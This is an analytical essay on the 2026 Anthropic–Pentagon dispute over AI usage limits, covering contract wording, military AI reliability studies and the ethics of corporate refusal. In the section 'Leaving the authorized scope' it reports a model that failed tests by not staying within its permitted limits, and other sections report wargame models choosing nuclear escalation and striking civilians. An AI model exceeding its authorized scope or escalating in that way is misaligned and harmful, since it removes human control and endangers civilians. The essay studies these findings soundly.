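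| OpenAI, March | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data | Contractual, and apparently stricter than the law |
| OpenAI, both versions | Model runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff | Technical |
| Google, April (as reported) | System "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control" | Contractual, in weak words |
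| Google, April (as reported) | Google adjusts its safety settings when the government asks | Technical, but the customer can have it loosened |

OpenAI's February wording drew immediate criticism. The Decoder wrote that "all lawful use" left "plenty of wiggle room" in the company's red lines. The weapons clause, for example, applies only where some other rule already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a human decision on each attack. OpenAI's additional red line, against automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores, has the same weakness because the contract covers only decisions that already require a human's approval.

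The March amendment went further. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws," and a government lawyer could argue from that phrase that the clause forbids only what the law already forbids. But the next sentence records the Department's understanding that the limit covers the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information." Those words would have almost no effect if the clause still allowed every legal purchase. Because the amendment says "intentionally" and "deliberate," it still leaves out Americans whose records turn up in a search aimed at someone else. Even so, the Department had agreed to a written limit on the kind of data Amodei singled out, on the same day Michael completed his risk memorandum about Anthropic.

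OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. The two clauses OpenAI printed do not include that assurance. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messaging that week had raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

OpenAI defended the deal as having "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments," including Anthropic's. It has a point about enforcement, because Anthropic could not see what the Department asked Claude Gov, whereas OpenAI says its filters and staff let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract rules out. That argument does not cover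 a model that picks targets in a data center and sends the coordinates to a drone.

OpenAI responded to the worry that the government might loosen the rules by saying that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today." In the clauses it published, however, only Directive 3000.09 is cited in a specific dated version, and "applicable law" would more naturally mean whatever law applies at the time. Other parts of the contract may be clearer. NSPM-11 poses a separate problem for OpenAI's technical limits, because a company that runs its own filters on its own cloud appears to have the kind of capability that Trump told agencies no supplier should have.

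Google kept less control. Its contract reportedly gives it no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making." Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticizing the contract for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions." "Should not" usually expresses a weaker obligation than "shall not," the wording in OpenAI's amendment. The veto clause also depends on the word "lawful," so if Google thought a use was illegal and the Department disagreed, they would have to settle that question before knowing whether Google had a say. In a statement in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Google described its government work in terms of logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance.

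### One standard for every supplier

The practical case for "all lawful uses" is that separate limits from each developer would be hard to follow. The Department buys models from several companies, and its contractors build those models into their own products. If every developer wrote its own limits, an analyst would need to know which model a product used before knowing what the product could be used for, and a product that combined three models would carry three sets of limits. Military personnel already train on the law and have lawyers to ask about it. Company usage policies have no comparable body of training and precedent, and a company can rewrite its policy.

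The term's meaning also changes automatically when the law does. If Congress banned the purchase of Americans' location data, every contract with this clause would become stricter the same day. "Lawful" is vague in some cases, but so are "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous."

Uniformity is a good reason to give every supplier the same terms, but those terms don't have to be "all lawful uses". The Department could have written OpenAI's March amendment into all its AI contracts, and its staff would still have had a single standard, with one more rule. OpenAI says it asked for every AI company to be offered the same terms. A defender of the Department could answer that each supplier would want a different extra rule, and that the law is the only set of rules they already share.

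### Consent given in advance

Some critics object to the term because it is new, and the blogger thezvi called it "highly unusual language" in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. That is a weak objection by itself, since the Department also buys trucks and rifles without asking the makers which missions they approve of.

The better argument is that the law has gaps. It often permits something only because no legislature or court has yet considered it, as with profiles that a model assembles from purchased data. A developer that accepts "all lawful uses" consents to every such use before knowing what it will be. When the law is unclear, the Department's own reading prevails until a court rejects it, and if that reading is secret, the developer may never learn that the use was legally in question.

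The Department's side can reply that a red line fills the same gap by contract, in the opposite direction, and that Congress has not approved that either. So neither clause is neutral where the law sets no rule. But a developer's red line covers only its own model, and the Department can turn to a competitor. Hegseth's memorandum applies to every AI contract the Department signs. A developer that wants any limit beyond the law must therefore persuade the Department to make an exception, as OpenAI did in March, or give up the sale.

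## What the developer knows about its model's reliability

Anthropic defended its red lines partly on the ground that it knew its own product. In emails that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed, Amodei traced them to the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes." This argument has three premises:

1. Models fail in ways that matter for some uses.
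2. The developer knows those failures better than anyone else does.
3. Whoever knows a product's failures best should be able to forbid a use, and not merely warn against it.

If all three claims are true, the developer may forbid the uses in which its model's failures matter. The Department can reject that conclusion by denying any one of the claims.

### Simulated wars and crises

Much of the public evidence on how language models handle military decisions comes from games and questionnaires. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In half of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to choose how far to escalate, from not at all to using a nuclear weapon. The researchers varied which country was deciding, added sentences about threats to its survival, and asked every question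 five times, for about 380,000 answers. The models chose to use a nuclear weapon in under 2% of their answers on escalation, and Claude never did. The models chose to threaten nuclear force in 8% to 22% of those answers, depending on the model.

The inconsistency of the answers matters more for reliability. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, it picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer could not have known from one answer that the next might be very different. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

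In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, though it never started an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, but Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' other features. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions in any game.

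One version of Claude never used a nuclear weapon in Jensen and colleagues' experiment, while another from the same family usually did in Payne's. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation from a list, whereas Payne's models were trying to win a long contest against an opponent who bluffed. Someone who had seen only one set of results would have struggled to predict the other.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models on a task closer to choosing targets. In 90 simulated conflicts, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.90.

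These percentages do not carry over to the Department's systems. The models played national leaders or commanders without a real staff, classified intelligence or a superior who could overrule them, and the three that Drinkall tested are now old. Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but those models are now several generations old.

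The sensitivity to circumstances probably carries over, since it appeared in different models and different experiments. A new deadline, a different country or a second attempt can change what a model recommends. That is a good reason to test a model under the conditions in which people will use it. It also makes it harder for anyone, including the developer, to predict how a model will behave in combat.

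### Leaving the authorized scope

Developers also find failures in their own tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was permitted to do.

This failure is more relevant to autonomous weapons than the nuclear games are. A commander who releases a weapon that picks its own targets relies on it to stay within the mission's limits. A system that sometimes ignores such limits is unfit for that use, even if it recognizes tanks well. But the evidence is indirect, because OpenAI tested a general-purpose model, not a weapon. Engineers could also add physical limits, such as a drone's range, that no model can override.

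### Finding targets

Other kinds of software do much of the target recognition. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available image detectors on 80 military videos from France and Norway that no developer had been able to train on. The programs only had to find people and vehicles, some partly hidden by trees or rain. The best program approached 30% on average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalizes false finds. All the programs did poorly on small objects seen from the air. The researchers, who work for European defense companies and research institutes, concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

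Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time, according to the Department's own data. That figure measures object recognition, whereas Claude's work inside Maven was to rank targets by strategic importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. The software may also have improved since the Department measured it. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged.

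Evidence from real strikes is harder to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced Maven in Somalia, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. But the US also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the rise does not show that the software caused the harm. The findings do count against the claim that such tools had already been shown to protect civilians.

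### One error rate, two jobs

An example with invented numbers shows why the use matters. Suppose a model sorts items into two groups and gets 5% of each group wrong. An analyst gives it 10,000 documents, of which 100 are relevant. The model finds 95 of those and also flags 495 of the 9,900 irrelevant ones. The analyst reads 590 documents instead of 10,000, loses some time on the irrelevant ones and misses five relevant ones. For most purposes, this would be an excellent tool.

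Now suppose the items are 10,000 buildings in a city, of which 100 are military. The model, still right about 95% of them, flags 95 military buildings and 495 civilian ones. If an autonomous system attacked every flagged building, 84% of the buildings it hit would be civilian. The wrongly flagged buildings outnumber the correctly flagged ones because the city has 99 times as many civilian buildings as military ones.

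Human review changes the result. Suppose a reviewer checks every flagged building, judges correctly nine times out of ten, and must approve each attack. The table shows what remains on the list.

| Review | Civilian buildings | Military buildings | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 95 | 84% |
| One reviewer | 50 | 86 | 37% |
| Two reviewers who err independently | 5 | 77 | 6% |
| Two reviewers, but 100 of the model's errors come from an outdated database that both of them trust | 104 | 77 | 57% |

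Each reviewer in this example is worse than the model. A reviewer checking all 10,000 buildings alone would have flagged 990 civilian ones, twice as many as the model did. Review helps because the reviewer's mistakes usually fall on different buildings from the model's. When the reviewers and the model rely on the same bad record, a second or third reviewer adds little.

Review also takes time. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran would have taken about 167 hours, which 21 people could cover in one eight-hour shift. So the pace of targeting does not rule out review, but the Department would have to staff it.

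### The school in Minab

On the first day of that war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

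Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former officials blamed people, not AI, for the error. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, as in the last row of the table. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. According to that account, the inquiry also listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures. The available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school.

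The case supports the Department in one respect, because people are unreliable too, and a model's failures count against using it only if the alternative is better. The school had its own website, and an automated search might have found it. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error.

The case also poses a problem for Anthropic's position, because the company's red line on weapons left Claude free to rank targets for officers to approve. Reliability justifies that boundary only if the officer is likely to catch the model's mistakes. An officer who has only a minute and consults the same database will catch few of them. A developer worried only about errors should therefore care how well the officer reviews the targets, as well as whether a person gives the final approval.

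### What each side can know

The developer knows how it trained the model, which behaviors it tried to remove and how earlier versions went wrong. It can test a model before anyone else has access, which is how OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. It also hears about failures from many customers, whereas the Department sees only the failures it encounters itself.

The Department tests each new model before using it and knows what the model will be working on. In the example above, the developer could measure the 5% error rate. But suppose officers gave the model a shortlist of 200 buildings, half of them military. It would flag 95 military buildings and five civilian ones, so civilian buildings would make up 5% of the flagged buildings instead of 84%. Only the Department would know which kind of list its officers use, how old the database is and how many people check the result. Anthropic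 told the court that it had "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from government customers. That feedback could not show how Claude would perform in the two uses Anthropic prohibited.

Customers can also fix some failures themselves. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day wargame with a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature.

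The experiment covered only one model, with ten runs per setting, and measured escalation but not whether the countries achieved their goals. A model that always recommended peace talks would have scored very well. And if a short instruction can make a model more cautious, another may make it more aggressive. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer who tests a model on default settings may learn little about a system that a customer has carefully configured. Jensen and colleagues likewise recommend separate tests of any model that runs with its own instructions, documents and tools.

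The claim that the developer knows best is therefore strongest for faults that come from training and appear in many uses, such as a model acting beyond what it was authorized to do, and weaker for faults that depend on a mission's data and procedures. A weapon can have both kinds of fault, so neither the developer nor the user could judge its reliability well without the other's information.

The Department should consider a developer's motives when deciding how far to trust its claims. Sellers usually have reason to hide defects, so a company that admits one and risks losing a large contract deserves to be heard. But Anthropic's moral objections give the Department some reason to suspect that the company would exaggerate the technical problem.

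### Warning, declining to vouch and forbidding

A seller that knows of a defect can tell the buyer and let them decide. It can also decline to warrant the product for a certain use, which means it doesn't promise the product will work there and the buyer takes the risk. Or it can forbid the use. A ladder maker typically prints a maximum load and accepts no responsibility beyond it, but does not claim a right to stop the owner from overloading the ladder. Some drug makers have gone further and forbidden particular uses of their products.

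Knowing about a defect clearly gives the developer a reason to inform the buyer. It is less clear that this knowledge supports a prohibition, because that decision also depends on things the developer does not know. A unit about to be overrun might sensibly use a system that makes a mistake one time in ten. The developer may know the error rate better than the commander does, but the commander knows what will happen if the system stays off. Similarly, a weather forecaster knows the chance of a storm but does not decide whether a rescue helicopter flies.

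One argument for forbidding a use, rather than only warning the buyer about it, is that a warning protects only people who can act on it. A civilian who lives beside a target never sees the warning, and the buyer can accept a risk to itself but cannot consent for that civilian. Warnings also get lost between companies. An officer looking at a ranked list in Maven may not know which parts came from Claude. Some warnings would be too vague to help even if they arrived, since an officer can hardly prepare for a model that "sometimes exceeds its authority" without knowing when or how. Hegseth's January memorandum had also put speed first, so a developer could doubt that a warning would change much.

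The Department can answer that the law of war already obliges commanders to protect civilians, and that a contract could require Maven to display the warnings that would otherwise be lost. It could also offer to sign a statement that Anthropic does not vouch for Claude in autonomous weapons and that the Department accepts full responsibility. Anthropic's usage policy already describes the uses it lists as ones Claude is not ready for, which sounds more like a refusal to vouch than a ban. If reliability were Anthropic's only concern, the signed statement would address most of that concern.

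Refusing would not help the civilians. But a developer that refuses for their sake is relying on a duty not to contribute to reckless harm, and its technical expertise only lets it judge that the harm is likely. That expertise gives it a strong claim to be heard before the decision, but justifying a power to forbid the use also requires a premise about what a seller may refuse to take part in.

### When the limit should end

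If a reliability limit ends once the model is reliable enough, someone has to decide when that is. If the developer decides, it can keep raising the standard, or lower it when it needs the money. If the Department decides, it may approve the model too early because it wants the capability quickly. Congress created an independent weapons-testing office inside the Pentagon in 1983 for roughly this reason, but Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. An outside laboratory with security clearances could make the judgment if the developer shared its test results and the Department shared its data, but neither has an obvious incentive to do so.

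Any certifier would also need a pass mark. Suppose the two sides agreed that, without human review, no more than 1% of the buildings on the target list could be civilian. For the city in the example, the model could then wrongly flag only about one civilian building in 10,000, or 1/500 of the earlier rate. To be 95% confident of that, testers would have to run it on about 30,000 civilian buildings without a false alarm. The buildings would have to resemble those in the war, and the testers would have to repeat the test for every new model. If the standard were only to do better than today's human analysts, a model might meet it much sooner.

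Testers can check whether a model has identified a barracks correctly, but they have no such check on whether it gives good advice about escalation or about how much civilian harm an attack can justify. Jensen and colleagues built their benchmark without correct answers, partly because experts disagree, and they do not say how consistent a model's answers would need to be. If a developer forbids that kind of use until the model proves reliable, the customer has no test that could show it is, and the limit could last indefinitely.

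## Freedom to refuse and moral complicity

Two arguments for usage boundaries rest on a seller's freedom to decline a sale. Under freedom of contract, sellers may choose what they sell, to whom and on what terms. The argument from complicity is that people may refuse to help others do what they believe is wrong, even when the law allows it. Neither argument requires the seller to know more than the buyer, and both would hold even if Claude passed every test the Department could devise.

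### Choosing terms and customers

When an interviewer asked Amodei whether Anthropic knew better than the Pentagon, he mentioned the market before reliability. He said that under free enterprise "different folks can provide different products under different principles," according to CBS News' *AI executive Dario Amodei on the red lines Anthropic would not cross*.

On this argument, sellers have no duty to sell unless a promise or a law creates one, as laws do for utilities. A seller who may refuse a whole sale may also offer part of it, so a developer may offer its model for every purpose except two, and a customer who dislikes the offer can go elsewhere.

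The right to refuse a deal altogether does not always include the right to refuse part of it. An employer may leave a job unfilled, but may not fill it on condition that the new employee votes for a particular candidate. Voting is the employee's own business, and Hegseth could say the same of how the military fights. But Anthropic's condition covered only what the Department did with Claude. In that respect it was closer to a landlord's ban on smoking in the apartment, which leaves the tenant free to smoke elsewhere.

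It also matters whether the customer can go elsewhere. The Department lost the model it liked best, but it still had a choice, since three other suppliers had agreed to its terms by late February. If every leading developer insisted on the same two clauses, the Department would have much more reason to call them an imposition.

Freedom of contract also protects the Department, which may insist on its own terms and buy nothing if it cannot get them. Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026) reports that experts agree the government decides which restrictions to accept, "if and when the government can find a willing partner." Freedom of contract therefore explains why either side could walk away in February, but it gives neither a reason to do so, and it protects a seller who refuses out of spite as well as one who refuses on principle.

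### Contributing to someone else's wrong

The argument from complicity gives developers a reason to refuse some uses. One of the most detailed accounts of complicity is *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a physician who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. They distinguish people who commit a wrong together from people who contribute to a wrong that others commit. Someone who approves of the wrong, or keeps company with the wrongdoer, may deserve criticism but has not contributed to it.

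Lepora and Goodin judge a contributor by how bad the wrong is, how knowingly and freely the contributor acted, and how much the contribution mattered. Roughly speaking, they multiply these factors, so someone who could not have known, or whose act could have made no difference, bears no blame for contributing, however bad the wrong is. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds separate blame.

They also hold that complicity can be the right choice. In 1994, aid agencies fed and treated Rwandan refugees in camps controlled by men who had carried out the genocide and who took some of the aid. Some aid workers left. Those who stayed were complicit to some degree but may still have done the right thing. Similarly, a developer's complicity in a wrongful use is a reason to refuse, but the needs of national defense might outweigh that reason.

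The developers that supply the Department contribute more directly to what it does than a steel maker whose metal ends up in a bomb.

| | Steel maker | Anthropic, with Claude Gov | OpenAI, under its 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work after delivery | None | Trains replacement models, responds to feedback | Runs the model for every request |
| Knowledge of particular uses | None | Almost none | Some, through its filters and staff |
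| Power to stop a use | None | None | Some, through its filters |

Anthropic also shaped its product for this customer. Its CEO said in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that the company was the first to make custom models for national security. OpenAI's arrangement makes its limits easier to enforce, but it also gives the company less excuse if a forbidden use gets past its filters, because OpenAI would have processed the request on a system it was supposed to be watching.

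Anthropic cannot change or take back a version of Claude Gov already on a classified network, much as a gunmaker cannot take back a rifle it has sold. But supplying a retrained version requires a new decision. Suppose a developer delivers a model in March, learns in June that analysts have used it to profile protesters, and delivers a better one in September. It can plead ignorance only for the first delivery. If the analysts would otherwise have kept using the old model, the second delivery adds only the improvement, but the developer adds it knowingly.

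The developer also cannot easily improve the model for innocent work alone. A general-purpose model that gets better at summarizing repair manuals will probably get better at summarizing people's lives. If a customer promises not to use it for that and secretly breaks the promise, the developer's model has still done the work. But the developer is less responsible, because it withheld permission and had some reason to trust the customer. A developer that accepts "all lawful uses" has given permission in advance.

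### Legal and still wrong

Complicity requires a wrong, but the wrong need not be a crime. Fourteen Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) argued this in a brief supporting Anthropic, submitted to the D.C. Circuit in March. They wrote that being technically feasible or "legally permissible" does not make a use of a tool appropriate.

The theologians would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons were perfectly reliable. Catholic teaching on just war requires an attacker to judge whether the force is proportionate to the military goal and to spare noncombatants. The theologians hold that each of these requires a particular human judgment, "not mere pattern matching." A critic could answer that civilians care about surviving, so a machine that killed fewer of them than soldiers do would serve the rule better. The disagreement is over whether an attacker owes civilians only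 the best result or also a decision made by a person.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said his company was not categorically opposed to autonomous weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*. He did not want to contribute to the reckless use of weapons that were likely to kill the wrong people.

The theologians and Anthropic agree more closely on surveillance, but their reasons don't cover the same people. The theologians argue that treating private relationships as data violates human dignity, and that mass surveillance moves power from local communities to a remote authority. The dignity argument seems to protect foreigners as well as Americans. Anthropic's red line covers only Americans, which makes sense if the wrong is that surveillance gives a government power over the citizens who are supposed to control it.

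The theologians filed with the court again in October, when Anthropic asked all of the court's judges to rehear the case. Daniel Payne reports in *Catholic Moral Theologians Urge Federal Court To Support 'Clear Boundaries'* that they again called the company "a responsible and moral corporate citizen." Foretek (2026), in Law360, dates the filing to October 20, the same day as the former security officials' brief.

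Brian Patrick Green, one of the March brief's four main authors, had been taking part in conversations with Anthropic since January, some lasting days, according to Jenkins in *The Vatican and AI Brand Anthropic Are Working Together*. The brief states that no outsider wrote or paid for it, and its position on weapons is stricter than Anthropic's.

### Whether a company has a conscience

Amodei wrote that "we" could not in good conscience agree. O'Brien (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, took "we" to mean the company. The economist Milton Friedman would have objected, because he argued in a 1970 essay for the New York Times Magazine that only people have responsibilities, and that a manager who pursues social goals with shareholders' money is in effect taxing them.

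Friedman's complaint is weaker against Anthropic than against many companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and its investors knew that when they invested. Friedman also accepted that managers should follow both law and ethical custom.

The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can act for reasons of its own, because it has a structure that settles who decides and policies that make the result the company's decision rather than one manager's. Christian List and Philip Pettit made the argument more exact in *Group Agency* (2011), using cases where a group's majority votes on related questions conflict. Suppose a board has a policy of refusing a use when the use is wrong and the company's model would contribute substantially to it. Separate majorities may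 agree that each condition is met, even though most members oppose refusing because they reject one condition or the other.

| Director | Is the use wrong? | Would the model contribute substantially? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two questions and applies its policy, the company refuses, even though two of its three directors would have sold. A company that wants to stay consistent has to reason from its own commitments in this way, so its judgment can differ from that of most of its directors.

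The bioethicist Mark Wicclair, in *Conscientious Objection in Health Care* (2011), defends some refusals by doctors and nurses largely because acting against one's deepest beliefs damages one's moral integrity. A doctor who does so may feel guilty for years, but a company has no feelings. List and Pettit also do not think that groups should have all the rights of people.

The argument from complicity requires only that a company can be responsible for what it contributes to. Anyone who blames Anthropic for its part in the war with Iran already accepts this, and it would be strange to hold a company accountable for taking part while denying that it may refuse.

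### The people who build the model

Employees can object to their company's work on grounds of conscience. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that was using the company's software to identify objects in drone footage. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war," and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in 2025 and reportedly agreed to classified work in April 2026. Maven continued without Google and later used Claude.

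Staff organized again in 2026, this time across companies. In February, hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing the two uses. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. The signatories were a small, self-selected part of a large workforce, so the letter and brief do not show what most employees thought. If the companies had refused together, as the open letter asked, each could have done so without handing the work to a rival, but the Department would have lost the alternative suppliers that make a refusal easy to defend as freedom of contract.

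A company could protect objectors by excusing them from the work, as many hospitals do, without refusing the customer. That might have worked for Maven, a separate project with its own team. It works badly for a general-purpose model, because the people who train it contribute to every use. But a refusal by the whole company also overrides employees who think that helping the military is their duty, and who may feel as strongly as the objectors do.

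### Entering the defense market by choice

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in *Conscientious Objection in Medicine* (2006) that people who will not provide legal, beneficial care should not become doctors. With Udo Schüklenk, he later added that nobody forces doctors into the profession, which holds a monopoly on the services patients need. The Department could similarly argue that nobody made Anthropic sell to the military, and that a company that objects to what militaries lawfully do could have kept to civilian products.

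The adaptation has weak points. Anthropic had its two limits from the beginning and the Department bought Claude anyway, so the Department was the one asking for new terms. Defense suppliers also hold no licensed monopoly, and the Department is a more powerful customer than a patient in a rural clinic. AI companies also don't generally seem to expect non-negotiable terms. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at such firms, who found the Department attractive as a customer and preferred negotiated contracts to fixed requirements.

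Wicclair's position lies between Savulescu's and an unlimited right to refuse. He would let professionals refuse if they give notice and do not impede access or impose excessive burdens. Anthropic gave notice and offered to help with the changeover. Replacing Claude took the Department more than seven months during a war, a serious burden, though Anthropic had also offered to keep supplying the model with its red lines in place.

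Some doctors who refuse to provide a treatment also refuse to refer patients to a colleague who will, because they regard the referral as complicity. By that standard, Anthropic's offer to help another supplier take over was a compromise, since the new supplier might allow both uses.

### Remote and replaceable

An AI developer is separated from a missile strike by the contractor who builds the product, the analyst who uses it and the officer who orders the strike. Each makes a free choice, and it is natural to blame the officer most. But a developer's distance from a strike doesn't determine how much it contributed. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) describes Maven as using Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them and help match weapons to them. That is a central contribution, even though Anthropic's engineers are far from the battlefield.

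A harder objection is that refusing makes little difference when someone else will do the work instead. In a 1973 essay against utilitarianism, Bernard Williams imagined a chemist named George who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that George could still have good reason to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Critics say this puts George's wish to avoid wrongdoing ahead of other people's welfare.

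OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic, so the comparison with George is close. But OpenAI's March amendment limited the Department's use of purchased data. A refusal that draws public attention may therefore change the next supplier's terms, although nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much Anthropic's refusal changed OpenAI's.

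### Minab and selective refusal

Amodei estimates that Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of the uses the Department wanted. Critics ask how a company that accepts those uses can object to the rest on grounds of conscience. The question became more pointed when Emily Chang raised the missile strike on the school in Minab while interviewing him for Bloomberg's The Circuit, in *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, released on June 10, 2026.

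The Next Web reported that Amodei called the strike terrible and said "we don't know exactly how these models were used." He thought Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been followed. Paul (2026), in *Amodei smiles awkwardly, says Claude use in strike that killed 120 girls*, quotes him describing the models' reported role as a "use case that doesn't even violate our red lines." According to a translation in *O da boyun eğdi!*, a hostile report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, he added that he feared far worse from uses that did cross those lines, and that he thought the military's use of the models was good on balance.

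The Next Web objected that someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know that the principle was obeyed. This is only partly right. Amodei could know that Maven's procedure requires an officer's approval without knowing whether Claude had any part in this strike, but he could not know how carefully the officer had looked. His ignorance only partly excuses him, because Anthropic agreed to supply a network it could not monitor.

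Tangermann, in *Anthropic Cofounder Travels to Vatican, Tells Pope They're Finding "Unsettling" Things*, accuses Anthropic of inconsistency because it sent a co-founder to help present Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI while its model assisted a war. The charge would succeed against a pacifist, but Amodei believes that the United States should have a strong military, so he can support a war effort and still object to particular methods.

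Selective objectors have long had a harder time than pacifists. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Congress could limit draft exemptions to people who opposed all war, excluding those who opposed only the war in Vietnam. Selective claims are harder to check and easier to confuse with politics. But a person who objects to one war, or one weapon, may have thought about it more carefully than someone who objects to everything. A better test of sincerity is whether the objector applies a stated principle consistently and makes sacrifices for it, and Anthropic made considerable sacrifices for its position.

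Whether the developer applies the principle consistently depends on whether an officer really decides on each attack. If so, the officer is the main wrongdoer when an attack is wrong, and the developer is a contributor. If a system selects and attacks targets on its own, nobody makes that final decision, and the developer's part in the wrong grows. The Next Web reports that American forces had struck 13,000 targets by April 6, about 340 a day. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that approval at such speed could become a "rubber stamp." If officers approve targets without examining them, the developer's part grows almost as much as it would if no person were involved.

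## Private refusal as a check on the state

An officer who has to approve a strike can refuse, and so can an analyst whose superior wants a list of the government's critics. Some supporters of usage boundaries argue that AI could take such people out of the process, and that developers should be able to refuse in their place. Complicity can give a developer reason to refuse even when the refusal changes nothing, but this argument works only if the refusal protects someone. It has three premises:

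1. Large abuses of state power have needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom could refuse.
2. Capable AI can do those people's work.
3. Only a few developers can supply such AI, so they are among the last people who can still refuse.

If all three are true, the limits that developers place on government use help protect citizens.

### Governing with fewer people

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that autocracies are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, because people often balk at cruelty. Democracies also have safeguards that stop the army and the intelligence agencies from turning on citizens. Amodei thought a government could get around these safeguards because AI tools "require so few people to operate." His main fear about autonomous weapons was that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.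 Better engineering could resolve concerns about the weapons' reliability, but it would make this danger worse.

The essay's limits do not quite match Anthropic's red lines. Amodei called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate," but Anthropic did not make propaganda a red line. He treated autonomous weapons as a harder case because democracies might need them for defense.

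AI can already do much of the work of surveillance. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) summarizes an essay in which Alex Randall of the Center for Humane Technology notes that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had files on about one person in three but too few officers to read them all. The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 East Germans. At that ratio the United States would need about 1.9 million, more than its entire active-duty military. A government that used a model to read the files could manage with far fewer, which would leave fewer people able to expose the program, as Snowden, a single contractor, exposed the bulk collection of phone records.

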